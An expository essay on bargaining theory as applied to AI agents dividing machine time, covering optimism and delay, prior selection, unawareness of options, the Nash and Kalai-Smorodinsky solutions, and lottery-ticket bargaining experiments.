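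In the final round, whoever makes the offer can take all 100 hours, and each agent thinks it has an 80% chance of making it, so each expects 80 hours. One round earlier, waiting is worth 72 hours to each. Together they would need 144 hours to settle, but only 100 are available, so they wait.

Now suppose there is no final round. Let v be the hours that each agent expects before it knows who will make the offer. The agent making the offer has to give the other 0.9v, which is what refusing is worth, and keeps the rest. So:

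v = 0.8(100 − 0.9v) + 0.2(0.9v)

This gives v = 51.9. Waiting is worth 46.8 hours to each agent, or 93.5 between them, so 100 hours are enough for both. They settle in the first round, and the one making the offer gets 53.2 hours. Making the offer is valuable only if the other side expects little from refusing. Each agent thinks it will make most of the offers, but neither thinks this is worth much, because the other side is also confident about the future.

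More optimism does not change the result. If the two agents' probabilities of making the offer add up to 1 + y, and a round of delay multiplies the value of the hours by δ, waiting is worth 100δ(1 + y)/(1 + δy) hours to them together, which is below 100 whenever δ is below 1. A deadline matters only when it is near. With the numbers above, agents with two to five rounds in total wait until the last, and those with six or more settle at once. Yildiz proved that parties agree immediately if both know they will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough.

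The result changes if the parties expect to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz let each party update its beliefs as it sees who gets to make offers. An optimist then expects that what the other side sees will persuade it to accept less. Suppose A and B know that evidence next week will show which of them has the stronger position, and that they will then divide the hours 80/20 in that agent's favour. If each is 80 per cent sure that it has the stronger position, each expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 hours from waiting. If a week's delay reduces the value by a tenth, waiting is worth 61.2 hours to each, and no division of the 100 hours today can give both that much. If the delay reduces the value by more than about 26 per cent, they settle today.

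Yildiz found that parties who learn in this way reach agreement on a date that is fixed from the start. However patient they are, they agree immediately if they learn slowly enough. But at any given speed of learning, they can delay for as long as one likes if they are patient enough. Optimism therefore delays agreement when each party expects the other to change its mind soon enough to make waiting worthwhile, or when a deadline is close.

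The litigants had a deadline because the judge's award came after the sixth bid and left nothing more to negotiate. Their position was therefore much closer to the final rounds of Yildiz's first model than to his open-ended talks. Two AI agents whose fallback is a single ruling by an administrator would be in the same position.

### The prior selection problem

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats each AI developer's choice of agent as a move in a game. Even developers who agree on what a fair outcome would be can deploy agents that play different equilibria, which is the problem of equilibrium selection. The standard solution for games with private information also requires a common prior, and nothing ensures that separately built agents will have one. An agent's "beliefs" may be some complicated property of a neural network, and many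 priors may be reasonable, especially about what another agent privately knows or wants.

His example is a threat, restated here in machine time. B demands 30 hours from A and threatens to block the machine otherwise, in which case A would lose 100 hours. A does not know whether B has committed itself to doing so. A loses 30 hours by giving in, and its expected loss from refusing is 100 hours times the probability that B is committed, so A gives in only if it puts that probability above 0.3. B commits itself only if it expects A to give in, which it predicts by assuming that A's estimate of the probability is the same as its own.

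If both agents use 0.5, A gives in, and if both use 0.2, B makes no threat. But if B uses 0.5 and A uses 0.2, B commits to its threat, A refuses to give in, and B blocks the machine, which is the worst outcome for both. A common prior avoids this outcome, but a common prior of 0.5 disadvantages A. A's developer would therefore prefer a low shared prior and B's developer a high one, so choosing the prior is also a bargaining problem.

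Clifton suggests that developers could agree beforehand on how their agents will arrive at a shared probability in high-stakes encounters. They might agree on a measure of how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen, and use the probability that fits best. This might be better than averaging the agents' reported beliefs, which would not work well because A would gain by understating its figure.

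One commenter on the post objected that developers who can coordinate this closely might as well deploy a single agent. The commenter argued that where they cannot, the real trouble is that neither agent knows who its partner is, and that the language of priors and equilibria leads people towards solutions that work only for ideal reasoners. Another commenter replied that there are good reasons to want many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power, and that developers may have room to agree on only a few things in advance. Clifton saw an advantage in the formal treatment, which shows that the problem remains even when both agents reason perfectly. The objection is still fair about scope, because the litigants read the evidence badly and a shared prior would not have fixed that.

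The same commenter raised a more technical difficulty. If A has an accurate belief about B, and B's mind includes an accurate belief about A, then A seems to need a complete belief about itself, which is usually impossible. The reply was that both agents can hold beliefs over one set of possible worlds, each of which specifies the state of every agent's memory. A's beliefs about B's beliefs then follow from A's beliefs about the worlds. The agents must agree on which worlds are possible, but they can assign them different probabilities.

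Even if two agents have identical beliefs, their developers could write those beliefs down differently. Yildiz (2015), in *Invariance to representation of information*, notes that many types, from different games, can represent the same information. He therefore studies an invariance requirement, under which a party should act the same way in every model that gives it the same beliefs, including its beliefs about the other party's beliefs. In his example, there are 81 ways to pick one equilibrium for each of six related games, and only three meet the requirement. He proves that, under weak assumptions about the solution concept, some selection always meets it if each model has finitely many types. Two developers who followed the requirement in his example could still choose different selections from the three.

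Clifton notes that the agents may not even be modelling the same game, in which case agreeing on probabilities would not be enough.

### Several models that fit the same behaviour

Agents can fail to correct their beliefs about each other however much they watch what the other does. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* shows this with the ultimatum game. One party proposes a division, which the other can accept or refuse, and if they refuse, both get nothing. People often refuse low offers. They may resent unfairness, or they may want a reputation for refusing so that later offers will be better.

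Suppose B regards any offer below 40 of the 100 hours as unfair. Accepting such an offer causes B resentment equivalent to losing F hours, and refusing it gains B an expected I hours in later negotiations. B therefore accepts an offer below 40 only if it is greater than F + I. If A watches B for long enough, it can learn that F + I is 20, but not whether F is 15 and I is 5 or the reverse, because B would accept and refuse the same offers in both cases.

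The difference matters once A and B meet in a negotiation that both know will not be repeated. Reputation now has no value, so B accepts anything above F. Suppose F is really 15, but A started out 90 per cent sure that B cares mostly about reputation and has an F of 5. Nothing A has seen could have changed that probability. If A offers slightly more than 5 hours, it expects to keep 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 hours on average. If it offers slightly more than 15, B is sure to accept and A keeps 85. A therefore makes the lower offer, B refuses, and both get nothing.

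Clifton acknowledges that he chose the prior to produce a bad result. A has to be more than 89 per cent sure of the wrong model to make this mistake. If A thought the two models equally likely, it would offer 15 hours and reach a deal. The confusion also depends on the kind of data A has. If A had watched B in negotiations that B knew to be one-off, it would have seen B accept offers between 15 and 20 hours and refuse those between 5 and 15, a pattern that only one of the two models allows.

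Clifton expects the difficulty to be worse between agents than when an AI system infers what a person wants. An agent may have to model the other's model of itself, which increases the number of candidate models, and the other may deliberately hide what it wants or knows. He suggests choosing the starting probabilities with care and ensuring that agents can reason over many models that fit equally well. Without such measures, two developers could train agents on the same record of past negotiations and end up with different models of the same counterpart. Adding more records of the same kind would not make the models agree.

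## Leaving possible agreements out of the model

Two agents can agree on the fallback and the probability of every event and still differ about which divisions are possible. Suppose both fallbacks are zero hours again, and an old usage policy for the machine limits agent B to 60 of the 100 hours. A's developer builds this cap into A's model. B's developer believes the policy has lapsed and ignores it. B's model includes divisions such as 30 hours for A and 70 for B, which A's model leaves out.

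### A cap on B's share

The cap doesn't change which division Nash's formula selects, because it removes only divisions with a smaller product than 50/50. A cap of 40 hours on B's share would also rule out 50/50. The product x(100 − x), where x is A's share, falls as x rises above 50, so the formula would then select 60/40, the closest remaining division to 50/50.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that responds to both caps. Let m_A be the most that A could get in any feasible agreement that gives B at least its fallback, and let m_B be the same for B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is

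u_A = d_A + t(m_A − d_A)

u_B = d_B + t(m_B − d_B)

with t as large as the feasible set allows. Each party therefore achieves the same fraction, t, of the largest gain it could have hoped for. With a cap of 60, A could get at most 100 hours and B at most 60. Their shares are 100t and 60t, which add up to 100 when t is 0.625, so A gets 62.5 hours and B gets 37.5. With a cap of 40, t is 100/140 and the division is about 71.4/28.6. Without a cap, t is one half and the rule gives 50/50, as Nash's does.

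If both agents apply the same rule but only one of them models the cap, they claim these hours (A's claim comes first):

| Cap on B | Rule | Only A models the cap | Only B models the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nash | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| 60 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 + 50 = 112.5 | 50 + 37.5 = 87.5 |
| 40 | Nash | 60 + 50 = 110 | 50 + 40 = 90 |
| 40 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 71.4 + 50 = 121.4 | 50 + 28.6 = 78.6 |

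The claims add up to 100 only under Nash's formula with a cap of 60. Nash's independence axiom guarantees the total of 100 in this case because the model that leaves out some divisions still includes the one that the agents would choose from the full set. A cap of 40 removes that division, so the axiom no longer guarantees the total.

Small omissions can be cheap. If A's model allows only whole days, A's best even division is two days each, so it claims 48 hours. B claims 50, and two hours go unused. (A model can also list the same claim twice, which causes trouble in Harsanyi and Selten's theory.)

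The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is more sensitive to such differences, because every change in the cap changes the division. If A puts the cap at 60 and B puts it at 70, A claims 62.5 hours and B claims 41.2, a total of 103.7 when only 100 are available. Under Nash's formula, both would claim 50. Nash's formula depends only on which agreements are possible close to the chosen one, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also depends on the best deal each side could get. Neither agent expects to sign those extreme deals, so the agents' developers may have modelled them less carefully.

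### The argument over irrelevant alternatives

Nash defended the independence axiom with a thought experiment. Suppose A and B would settle on 50/50 if every division were possible. They should then be willing to promise each other not to consider any division that gives B more than 60 hours, since they would not choose one anyway. The promise puts them in the same position as two agents who face a cap of 60 hours for B, so those agents should choose 50/50 too.

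The parties in this story recognise 50/50 as the fair bargain before they give anything up. Critics object that an outside restriction can weaken one side before the talks begin. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) says the axiom has long been criticised because it requires the same choice even when a smaller feasible set greatly changes the balance of bargaining power.

Whether a cap weakens B depends on how the two sides bargain. If they take turns making offers, with a 10 per cent risk that talks collapse after each refusal, neither agent would propose 60 hours for B, so a cap of 60 changes nothing. With a cap of 40, B asks for 40 whenever it makes the offer. When A makes the offer, B accepts 36 hours, because that is 90 per cent of the 40 it could ask for in the next round. A therefore gets 64 hours if it goes first and 60 if B does. As the risk of collapse shrinks,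 the 64 falls towards 60, which is Nash's figure. Nash's formula therefore treats both caps correctly in this kind of negotiation. The critics have a stronger case where each side opens by asking for the most it could hope for and both then concede in proportion.

Nydegger and Owen, who later tested the axiom, used a restaurant example to show why the axiom is less obvious for two people than for one. A customer who prefers steak to roast beef would hardly switch to roast beef on hearing that the kitchen also has shrimp. But suppose two members of a dining club get a special price only if they order the same dish. One ranks steak first, roast beef second and shrimp last, and the other has the opposite ranking. When only steak and roast beef are on offer, they might well settle on steak. Once the waiter mentions shrimp, roast beef becomes the natural compromise. The axiom rules out this pattern,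 because it requires a pair that would choose roast beef from all three dishes to choose it from steak and roast beef alone.

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that, under Nash's formula, a party can end up with less when more agreements become possible, even if the change raises the most that party could get at every level of the other party's payoff (*A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*).

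The machine example illustrates this if the agents can run their jobs side by side. Each job then runs more slowly, so sharing is worth as much to each agent as 75 hours of sole use. The agents can also give one agent all the time or choose between arrangements by lottery. Nash's formula selects the shared run, with a product of 75 × 75 = 5,625.

Now suppose the machine also has a priority setting, under which A's job runs at full speed and B's job uses the capacity that A's leaves idle. This is worth 100 hours to A and 70 to B. The product of these gains is 7,000, so Nash's formula selects the priority setting, and B's gain falls from 75 to 70. Yet B's opportunities have improved, because if the agents used the priority setting with probability 3/4 and otherwise gave B the whole machine, A would still expect 75 hours and B would expect 77.5.

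Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom that rules this out. If the feasible set grows and the most A could get stays the same, B must not end up with less, and the same holds with the parties reversed. The most each agent could get was 100 hours both before and after the change, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats them equally and gives each about 76.9 hours, again by lottery.

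A short proof shows why the monotonicity axiom leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The utility scales can be chosen so that each party's fallback is 0 and the most it could hope for is 1. The solution is then the feasible point (t, t) with the largest t. The smaller set made up of that point, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and everything between them is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select (t, t) from it. Restoring the rest of the feasible set does not change the most either party could hope for, so by monotonicity neither may end up with less than t. No other feasible agreement gives both at least t, so (t, t) is the solution of the full problem.

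A defender of Nash's formula can answer that B's 75 hours depended on A having no better option. Compared with the priority setting, the Kalai-Smorodinsky compromise reduces A's gain by 23 per cent and raises B's by only 10 per cent. If neither side can compare its hours with the other's, percentages are a reasonable measure of who gives up more. But B can reply that the new setting took nothing away from it, so it should not have to lose hours so that A can gain. The two axioms express these two positions, and no rule can satisfy both while also meeting efficiency, symmetry and independence of utility scale.

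### A test with a dollar and sixty poker chips

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms on 60 male undergraduates, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. The two students in a pair sat across a table from each other. Each received a dollar for taking part and could earn more only if they agreed on a division.

| Condition | Nash's formula | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | All ten pairs chose |
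|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 freely | 50¢ / 50¢ | 50¢ / 50¢ | 50¢ / 50¢ |
| Divide $1, but player I may get at most 60¢ | 50¢ / 50¢ | 37.5¢ / 62.5¢ | 50¢ / 50¢ |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2¢ each to player I and 1¢ to player II | 60¢ / 30¢ | 60¢ / 30¢ | 40¢ / 40¢ |

The predictions treat cents as utility. In the chip condition, doubling the value of player I's chips only changes that player's utility scale, so both rules give each player 30 chips. The pairs instead gave 20 chips to player I and 40 to player II, so both received the same amount of money. Nydegger and Owen concluded that their subjects followed the independence axiom but violated the independence of utility scale, probably because people compare their gains whenever they can.

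The unanimous result supports the independence axiom less strongly than it appears to. A habit of dividing money equally would explain the results in all three conditions, since a cap of 60 cents still allows an equal division. A cap of 40 cents would have been a more revealing test, because it would have forced the pairs to choose between dividing the money unequally and leaving some of it unclaimed.

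Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, suggest that face-to-face bargaining may explain why the pairs did not vary at all. In their earlier experiment, anonymous subjects bargained through computer terminals over 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of a $1 prize. When one player could receive at most 60 tickets, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicted that the other would get 25 more than the capped player. On average, the other player got about two more among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, and about one fewer among the eight pairs in which each player knew only their own. Individual agreements did vary, but the cap had no visible effect in the predicted direction.

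In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) found support for the independence and monotonicity axioms, but rejected the independence of utility scale. Independence and monotonicity conflict only if utility scales are irrelevant. A rule that gives both parties equal gains in money satisfies both axioms, and it also fits Nydegger and Owen's results. These experiments do not show whether Nash or Kalai and Smorodinsky chose the better axiom, because the subjects seem to have rejected the assumption, shared by both theories, that utility scales are irrelevant.

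### Parties who see different games

So far, each agent has known about every division, and the agents have differed only about what the policy allows. An agent may also never have considered some deal, in which case it cannot assign the deal even a low probability. If developers agreed on a common prior for their agents, that would not solve the problem unless the prior covered the missing deal.

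One approach is the hypergame, a model Peter Bennett developed in the 1970s. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) defines it as a collection of perceived games, one for each agent, each with its own list of players, actions and preferences. In the survey's example, two agents play rock-paper-scissors, but agent 2 thinks rock and paper are the only available actions, so paper seems its best choice whatever agent 1 does. If agent 1 knows this, it plays scissors and wins.

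An agent in a hypergame may think its opponent is irrational when the opponent is choosing sensibly in the game it perceives. Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, applied this idea to decisions made under misperceptions in the oil shipping business. Hypergames usually record only how each agent ranks the outcomes, which avoids assigning precise values to them. But Nash's formula and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution need those values, so a hypergame of this kind can show that two agents see different sets of deals without showing which division either solution would select.

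Game theorists have a related approach, games with unawareness, which keeps the numerical payoffs. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) studied games in which players move in turn. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) summarises one of their examples, in which the first player would let the game continue if she knew which move the second player was going to make, but she is unaware that this move exists.

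A full model also has to include what each player thinks the other is aware of. *Quantum Penny Flip game with unawareness* (2018) describes a formalism with separate games for what is actually played, what Alice sees, what Alice thinks Bob sees, and so on. In its example, both players know every strategy and the actual game has only one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, but their beliefs about each other's awareness can lead them to a different outcome.

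The same can happen with the machine. Suppose both agents know about the priority setting, each believes that the other does not, and they have to make claims without talking first. Each then expects the other to claim the 75 hours from the shared run, so it also claims 75. Both get 75 hours, although both know of an arrangement that would have given each about 76.9.

### A deal that only one side has thought of

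Suppose instead that only A has thought of the priority setting, and both agents use Nash's formula. The formula selects the deal worth 100 hours to A and 70 to B in A's model, but still selects the shared run in B's. If A says nothing and claims 100, B claims 75. No arrangement gives A 100 hours and B more than 70, so both get nothing. If A mentions the setting first, both models contain the same deals, both agents select the priority setting, and their claims of 100 and 70 are compatible. A then gets 100 hours, compared with 0 if it stays silent and claims 100, or 75 if it stays silent and settles for the shared run.

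If only B has thought of the setting, B would lose five hours by mentioning it, so B has a reason to keep quiet and let both agents claim 75. A then loses the chance of 25 more hours. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A and B would each gain 1.9 hours if B mentioned the setting, so either would be willing to raise it.

In other cases, that rule gives an agent a reason to stay silent. Suppose both agents use it and believe that B's cap of 60 hours is in force, until A discovers that the policy has lapsed. If A tells B, A's share falls from 62.5 hours to 50. Under Nash's formula, A would lose nothing by telling B, because the division is 50/50 in either case. Neither rule, therefore, reliably leads agents to share every possibility they know of.

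Economists have found a similar incentive in the design of contracts. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one party, the principal, offers contracts to another, the agent, without knowing the agent's type, and may be unaware that some types exist. In one example, an agent of one type does best by not mentioning the type the principal is unaware of, because it gets a better contract from the unaware principal.

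Repeated dealings may reveal the missing option, but only if someone uses it. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) gives an example in which player 1 can leave a decision to player 2 but knows of only two of his three actions. Player 2's best action is the third one, which she discovers if she leaves him the decision. She may then want to play differently next time, so her original behaviour cannot last. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) models this as a sequence of games, where each round leads to a "discovered version" that includes whatever the players have just learned. They learn only from the moves they actually make, not from plans that never affect the course of play.

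If B keeps the priority setting to itself and the agents divide the machine every week, both claim 75 hours each time and get what they expect. Everything A sees fits its model, so it has no reason to look for a better arrangement. *Hypergames 101*, an introduction posted on the forum LessWrong, calls such an equilibrium "hypergame-preserving" because the players' models still differ after they play it. If instead only A knows about the setting and it claims 100 hours in a week when B claims 75, both lose that week's machine time. But if B can see A's claim, it learns that A has in mind some arrangement that is missing from B's model.

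## Lottery-ticket experiments and the choice of utility scale

Two agents can agree on the fallbacks, every probability and the full list of deals, and still use different numbers for their preferences. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Changing them changes none of a party's choices, even between lotteries, so those choices cannot show which scale is right. This matters only when a rule adds one party's utility to the other's or checks whether the two are equal.

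### Rules that need a common unit

Suppose both fallbacks are zero, each agent values every hour equally, and a modeller writes A's utility as 1 per hour and B's as 2. The equal-gains rule (also called the egalitarian solution) gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks and makes that gain as large as possible. If A gets x hours, the gains are x and 2(100 − x), which are equal when x is 66.7. The utilitarian rule selects the agreement with the largest sum of utilities, which here is 200 − x and is largest when A gets nothing. Nash's product is x × 2(100 − x), and the factor of 2 doesn't change which x maximizes it.

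| Utility per hour (A, B) | Equal gains | Largest sum | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| 1, 1 | 50 / 50 | Any full division | 50 / 50 |
| 2, 1 | 33.3 / 66.7 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |

In choosing the two scales, only the ratio between their units affects which division is selected here. The zero of each scale does not matter, because adding a constant to all of B's utilities changes neither B's gain over its fallback nor which division has the largest sum.

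In 1977 Ehud Kalai generalised the equal-gains rule to proportional solutions, which give the parties gains in a fixed ratio that need not be one to one. Choosing the ratio is equivalent to choosing the units of utility. For example, equalising gains when B's utility is 2 per hour gives the same division as giving A twice B's gain when B's utility is 1 per hour.

Suppose both agents use the equal-gains rule, but A's model assigns B a utility of 2 per hour and B's model assigns B a utility of 1. A claims 66.7 hours and B claims 50, which is 16.7 hours too many, so both get nothing. If they swap models, A claims 50 hours and B claims 33.3, and 16.7 hours go unused. If each agent's model assigns that agent 2 per hour and the other agent 1, each agent claims 33.3 hours under the equal-gains rule and all 100 under the utilitarian rule.

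Developers could also manipulate these scales. If B's developer expected A to accept whatever utilities it reported for B, it would report small numbers under the equal-gains rule and large ones under the utilitarian rule. It would have no reason to do either under Nash's formula.

### The case for comparing gains

*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two opposed views of utility in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utility numbers as having no meaning of their own, while the equal-gains and utilitarian rules treat them as measuring something concrete, such as willingness to pay. If A would pay £1 for an hour on the machine and B would pay £2, utilities of 1 and 2 per hour are no longer arbitrary, and the equal-gains rule gives each agent time that it values at about £67.

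When gains are measured in a common unit, the parties can use the equal-gains rule, under which nobody loses when new deals become possible. The rule selects the largest t for which both parties can gain t, and adding deals cannot make the old t impossible. Nash's formula and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both lack this property. B lost five hours under Nash's formula when the agents discovered the machine's priority setting, and A lost 12.5 hours under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when it turned out that the cap of 60 hours on B had lapsed. The equal-gains rule gives each agent 50 hours with or without that cap, and the priority setting raises both from 75 to 76.9 hours. Under this rule, an agent that knows of an extra deal therefore never loses by mentioning it.

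Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to larger groups in which some members can cooperate without the rest. They showed that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian rules have this kind of monotonicity.

However, the rule can waste hours. If B may receive at most 40 hours, the largest equal gain is 40 hours each, and 20 hours go unused. A variant called the maximin rule gives those 20 hours to A, for a division of 60/40. But if the cap then lapsed, the variant would select 50/50 and A would lose ten hours, so an agent in A's position would again have a reason not to mention that the cap had lapsed.

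### Dividing tickets for unequal prizes

Nydegger and Owen's subjects equalised their money, but that experiment treated cents as utility, so a defender of Nash could reply that the students' real utilities were unknown. Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment removed this objection by having subjects divide 100 lottery tickets, because each player either won a personal prize or got nothing.

When a player can only win or lose a prize, a modeller can set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0. Forty tickets, or a 40 per cent chance of winning, then have a utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk or the size of the prize. A larger prize changes only the unit of the player's utility, so Nash's formula predicts a 50/50 split of the tickets for any pair of prizes. Telling the players each other's prizes should also make no difference, because both already know how the tickets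 are divided.

In one of the games, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. A division of 50 tickets each gave the players equal chances of winning, while 75 for the player with the smaller prize and 25 for the other gave them equal expected winnings. In the eight pairs where each player knew only their own prize, the player with the smaller prize got 2.5 fewer tickets than the other on average. In the 11 pairs where both players knew both prizes, that player got 34.6 more on average, a division of about 67/33. Few pairs chose a division between 50/50 and 75/25, according to Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*. Agreements in games of this kind tended to cluster at equal tickets and at equal expected winnings.

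The pairs who did not know each other's prizes seemed to behave as Nash's theory predicts. Roth and Malouf suspected that these pairs were dividing equally whatever they could see, and tested this by having subjects divide chips, which they later exchanged for cents. In some games, player 1's chips plus twice player 2's could not exceed 150, so each additional chip for player 2 meant two fewer for player 1. Nash's formula gives 75 chips to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2. The pairs who did not know the value of each other's chips divided them almost equally, with player 1 getting only two to seven more on average. The independence of utility scale therefore failed even when neither player could compare their winnings in money.

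When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, player 1 got 35 to 52 more chips than player 2 on average. This split fell between one that gave both players equal chips and one that gave them equal money. Only seven of the 184 games in this experiment ended without an agreement.

Roth and Malouf also tested how many lottery tickets people would waste to keep shares equal. In one game, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and each could take the maximum without reducing the other's share. The strict equal-gains rule gives each player 30 tickets, while the maximin rule gives them 60 and 30. Of the 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 and 30 and one chose 30 each.

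### Varying who knew the prizes

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew the two prizes or neither knew the other's. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) added pairs in which only one player knew both. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and either neither player knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did. For half of the pairs, the instructions made it common knowledge who knew both prizes. The other players learned only that their opponent might or might not know them. Nash's formula still predicts a 50/50 split of the tickets, while equal expected winnings would give the $20 player 20 tickets and the $5 player 80.

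The division of lottery tickets depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. If that player knew only the $5 prize, agreements clustered around 50/50. Otherwise a second cluster appeared at 20/80. Crawford (2013) puts the average shift at more than half the distance to equal expected winnings in his lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics*.

Many pairs failed to agree, though Nash's formula predicts that none should. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give these rates of disagreement:

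| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The 33 per cent figure comes from the case in which a $5 player truthfully reports a small prize to an opponent who cannot check it. The opponent genuinely doubts the report, but the $5 player does not know this and, as Roth explains, may take the doubt for a bargaining ploy.

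When the arrangement was not common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached an agreement, but reached one less often, than those who knew only their own prize. The two effects cancelled out, so their average payoff was no higher. Roth points out that neither group could have gained by copying the other, as one would expect in equilibrium. These failures therefore do not show that the $5 players were bargaining badly.

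### Fairness or coordination

One explanation is that players compare their winnings and dislike inequality, in which case the model's utilities leave out something the players care about. Another is that information about prizes helps players to coordinate. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that an equal split can stand out simply because it is equal. Two players who know both prizes can split either the tickets or the expected winnings equally, so each has to guess which division the other will insist on, even if neither cares about fairness.

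Crawford favours the coordination explanation, partly because of what happened when only the $20 player knew both prizes. That player usually refused to reveal the larger prize, and many of the $5 players suspected unfair treatment but settled for 50/50 anyway. People trying to be fair would not hide the number that a fair division depends on, so the refusals are good evidence that the $20 players were not trying to be fair. The $5 players may still have cared about equality when it favoured them.

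Alvin Roth first guessed that knowing the prizes gave players more to say in the negotiation, and so more strategies. With Malouf and Murnighan, he tested this in 1981 by stating prizes in chips. In one condition, players knew how many chips were in each other's prize but not what the other's chips were worth in money, and they could not tell each other. They could make any argument about chips that other pairs had made about dollars, so game theory treats the two situations as strategically equivalent. Yet the pairs ignored the chips and agreed on about 50 tickets each. This counts against Roth's guess but is consistent with the other two explanations, that people care about money more than chips or that they expect others to treat money as the relevant measure.

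Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tried to change players' expectations while leaving everything else the same. Subjects with prizes of $40 and $10 played 25 games, knowing both prizes. In the first 15 games, subjects in two of the three groups unknowingly faced a computer, which steered one group towards 20/80 and the other towards 50/50. Members of the control group played each other throughout. In the last ten games, all subjects faced people from their own group and could see how their opponents had done in games 11 to 15.

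In those last ten games, the $40 players averaged 27 tickets per agreement in the 20/80 group, 43 in the control group and 50 in the 50/50 group, and the groups did not converge. In each group that had faced the computer, nine of the 50 games ended in disagreement, compared with 15 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A fixed taste for equal money cannot explain why people with the same prizes and information settled on such different divisions. But each group had only ten subjects. The computer also promoted only two divisions, both of which subjects in earlier experiments had reached without training, so the results do not show that people could learn to expect an arbitrary division.

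Coordination failure can also explain the disagreements. In Roth's 1985 model, players consider only the divisions that stand out. In a demand game with the $20 and $5 prizes, the $20 player claims either 50 or 20 tickets and the $5 player claims either 80 or 50. The talks fail if both make their larger claim. In one equilibrium, the $20 player claims 50 with probability 0.375 and the $5 player claims 80 with probability 0.6. Claiming 50 then gives the $20 player 0.4 × 50 = 20 tickets on average, the same as a safe claim of 20, and the $5 player expects 50 tickets either way. Disagreement therefore occurs in 22.5 per cent of games (0.375 × 0.6). When both players knew both prizes, the observed rates were 17 and 26 per cent. However, Crawford reports that a later, larger experiment found that the model does not fully explain how disagreement varies between settings.

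### Using only the order of preferences

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, for two parties, a rule that uses only the order in which each party ranks the agreements must either give neither party any gain or give all the gain to one of them. Using rankings alone is therefore little help in avoiding arguments over utility scales.

The machine example shows why. A's utility for x hours can be written as x and B's utility for y hours as y, so the utilities of every full division add up to 100. A's utility can also be written as x²/100 and B's as 100 − (100 − y)²/100. Each new utility still rises from 0 to 100 as the agent's hours do, so neither agent's ranking changes. The utilities of every full division still add up to 100, so the feasible set and the disagreement point are unchanged too.

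A rule that uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point must therefore select the same pair of utilities under both descriptions. If it selects (50, 50), A gets 50 hours under the original description and 70.7 under the new one, although neither agent's ranking has changed. The only full divisions that stay the same are those that give one agent everything. In *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2004) summarises the result that, for two parties, only dictatorial rules are independent of which utility functions represent the parties' preferences.

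With three agents, the result no longer holds. Suppose they are dividing the 100 hours and all have fallbacks of zero. The shares at which any two agents would use up all the hours if the third got its fallback are 50 each. All three cannot have 50, so the next step repeats the calculation with 50 as each agent's reference point in place of the fallback, which gives 25 each. Further steps give 37.5, then 31.25, and approach 33.3. Every step depends only on which agreements are possible, so rewriting the utilities as above would not change the hours. With two agents, the same procedure alternates forever between giving each of them 100 hours and giving each none. Kıbrıs shows that infinitely many rules for three agents depend only on the order of preferences.

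### Reward functions with a designer's scale

Developers train many AI agents to increase their reward, a number that a reward function assigns to each outcome. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant does not change which behaviour earns the most, so a developer can choose the size of the numbers for convenience. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 hours of machine time. A's developer gives 1 point per hour, while B's developer prefers rewards between 0 and 1 and gives 0.01. If the agents exchange reward functions and apply the equal-gains rule, A gets about one hour and B gets 99. Under the utilitarian rule, A gets all 100. Neither division reflects how much the agents or their users need the machine.

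The developers could rescale both functions so that each agent's fallback scores 0 and its best feasible deal scores 1. The equal-gains rule then becomes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is sensitive to any cap on one agent's hours.

Changing the units of a utility function doesn't affect the agreement Nash's formula selects, but changing the function's shape can. A developer who learns A's reward function only from people's rankings of outcomes may find that more hours are better but not whether the reward should be x or x²/100, so the choice depends on the developer's modelling assumptions. If B's utility equals its hours, Nash's formula gives A 50 hours with x and 66.7 with x²/100. If A models its own reward as x²/100 but B models A's reward as x, A claims 66.7 hours and B claims 50. The talks then fail because the claims exceed the 100 hours available.

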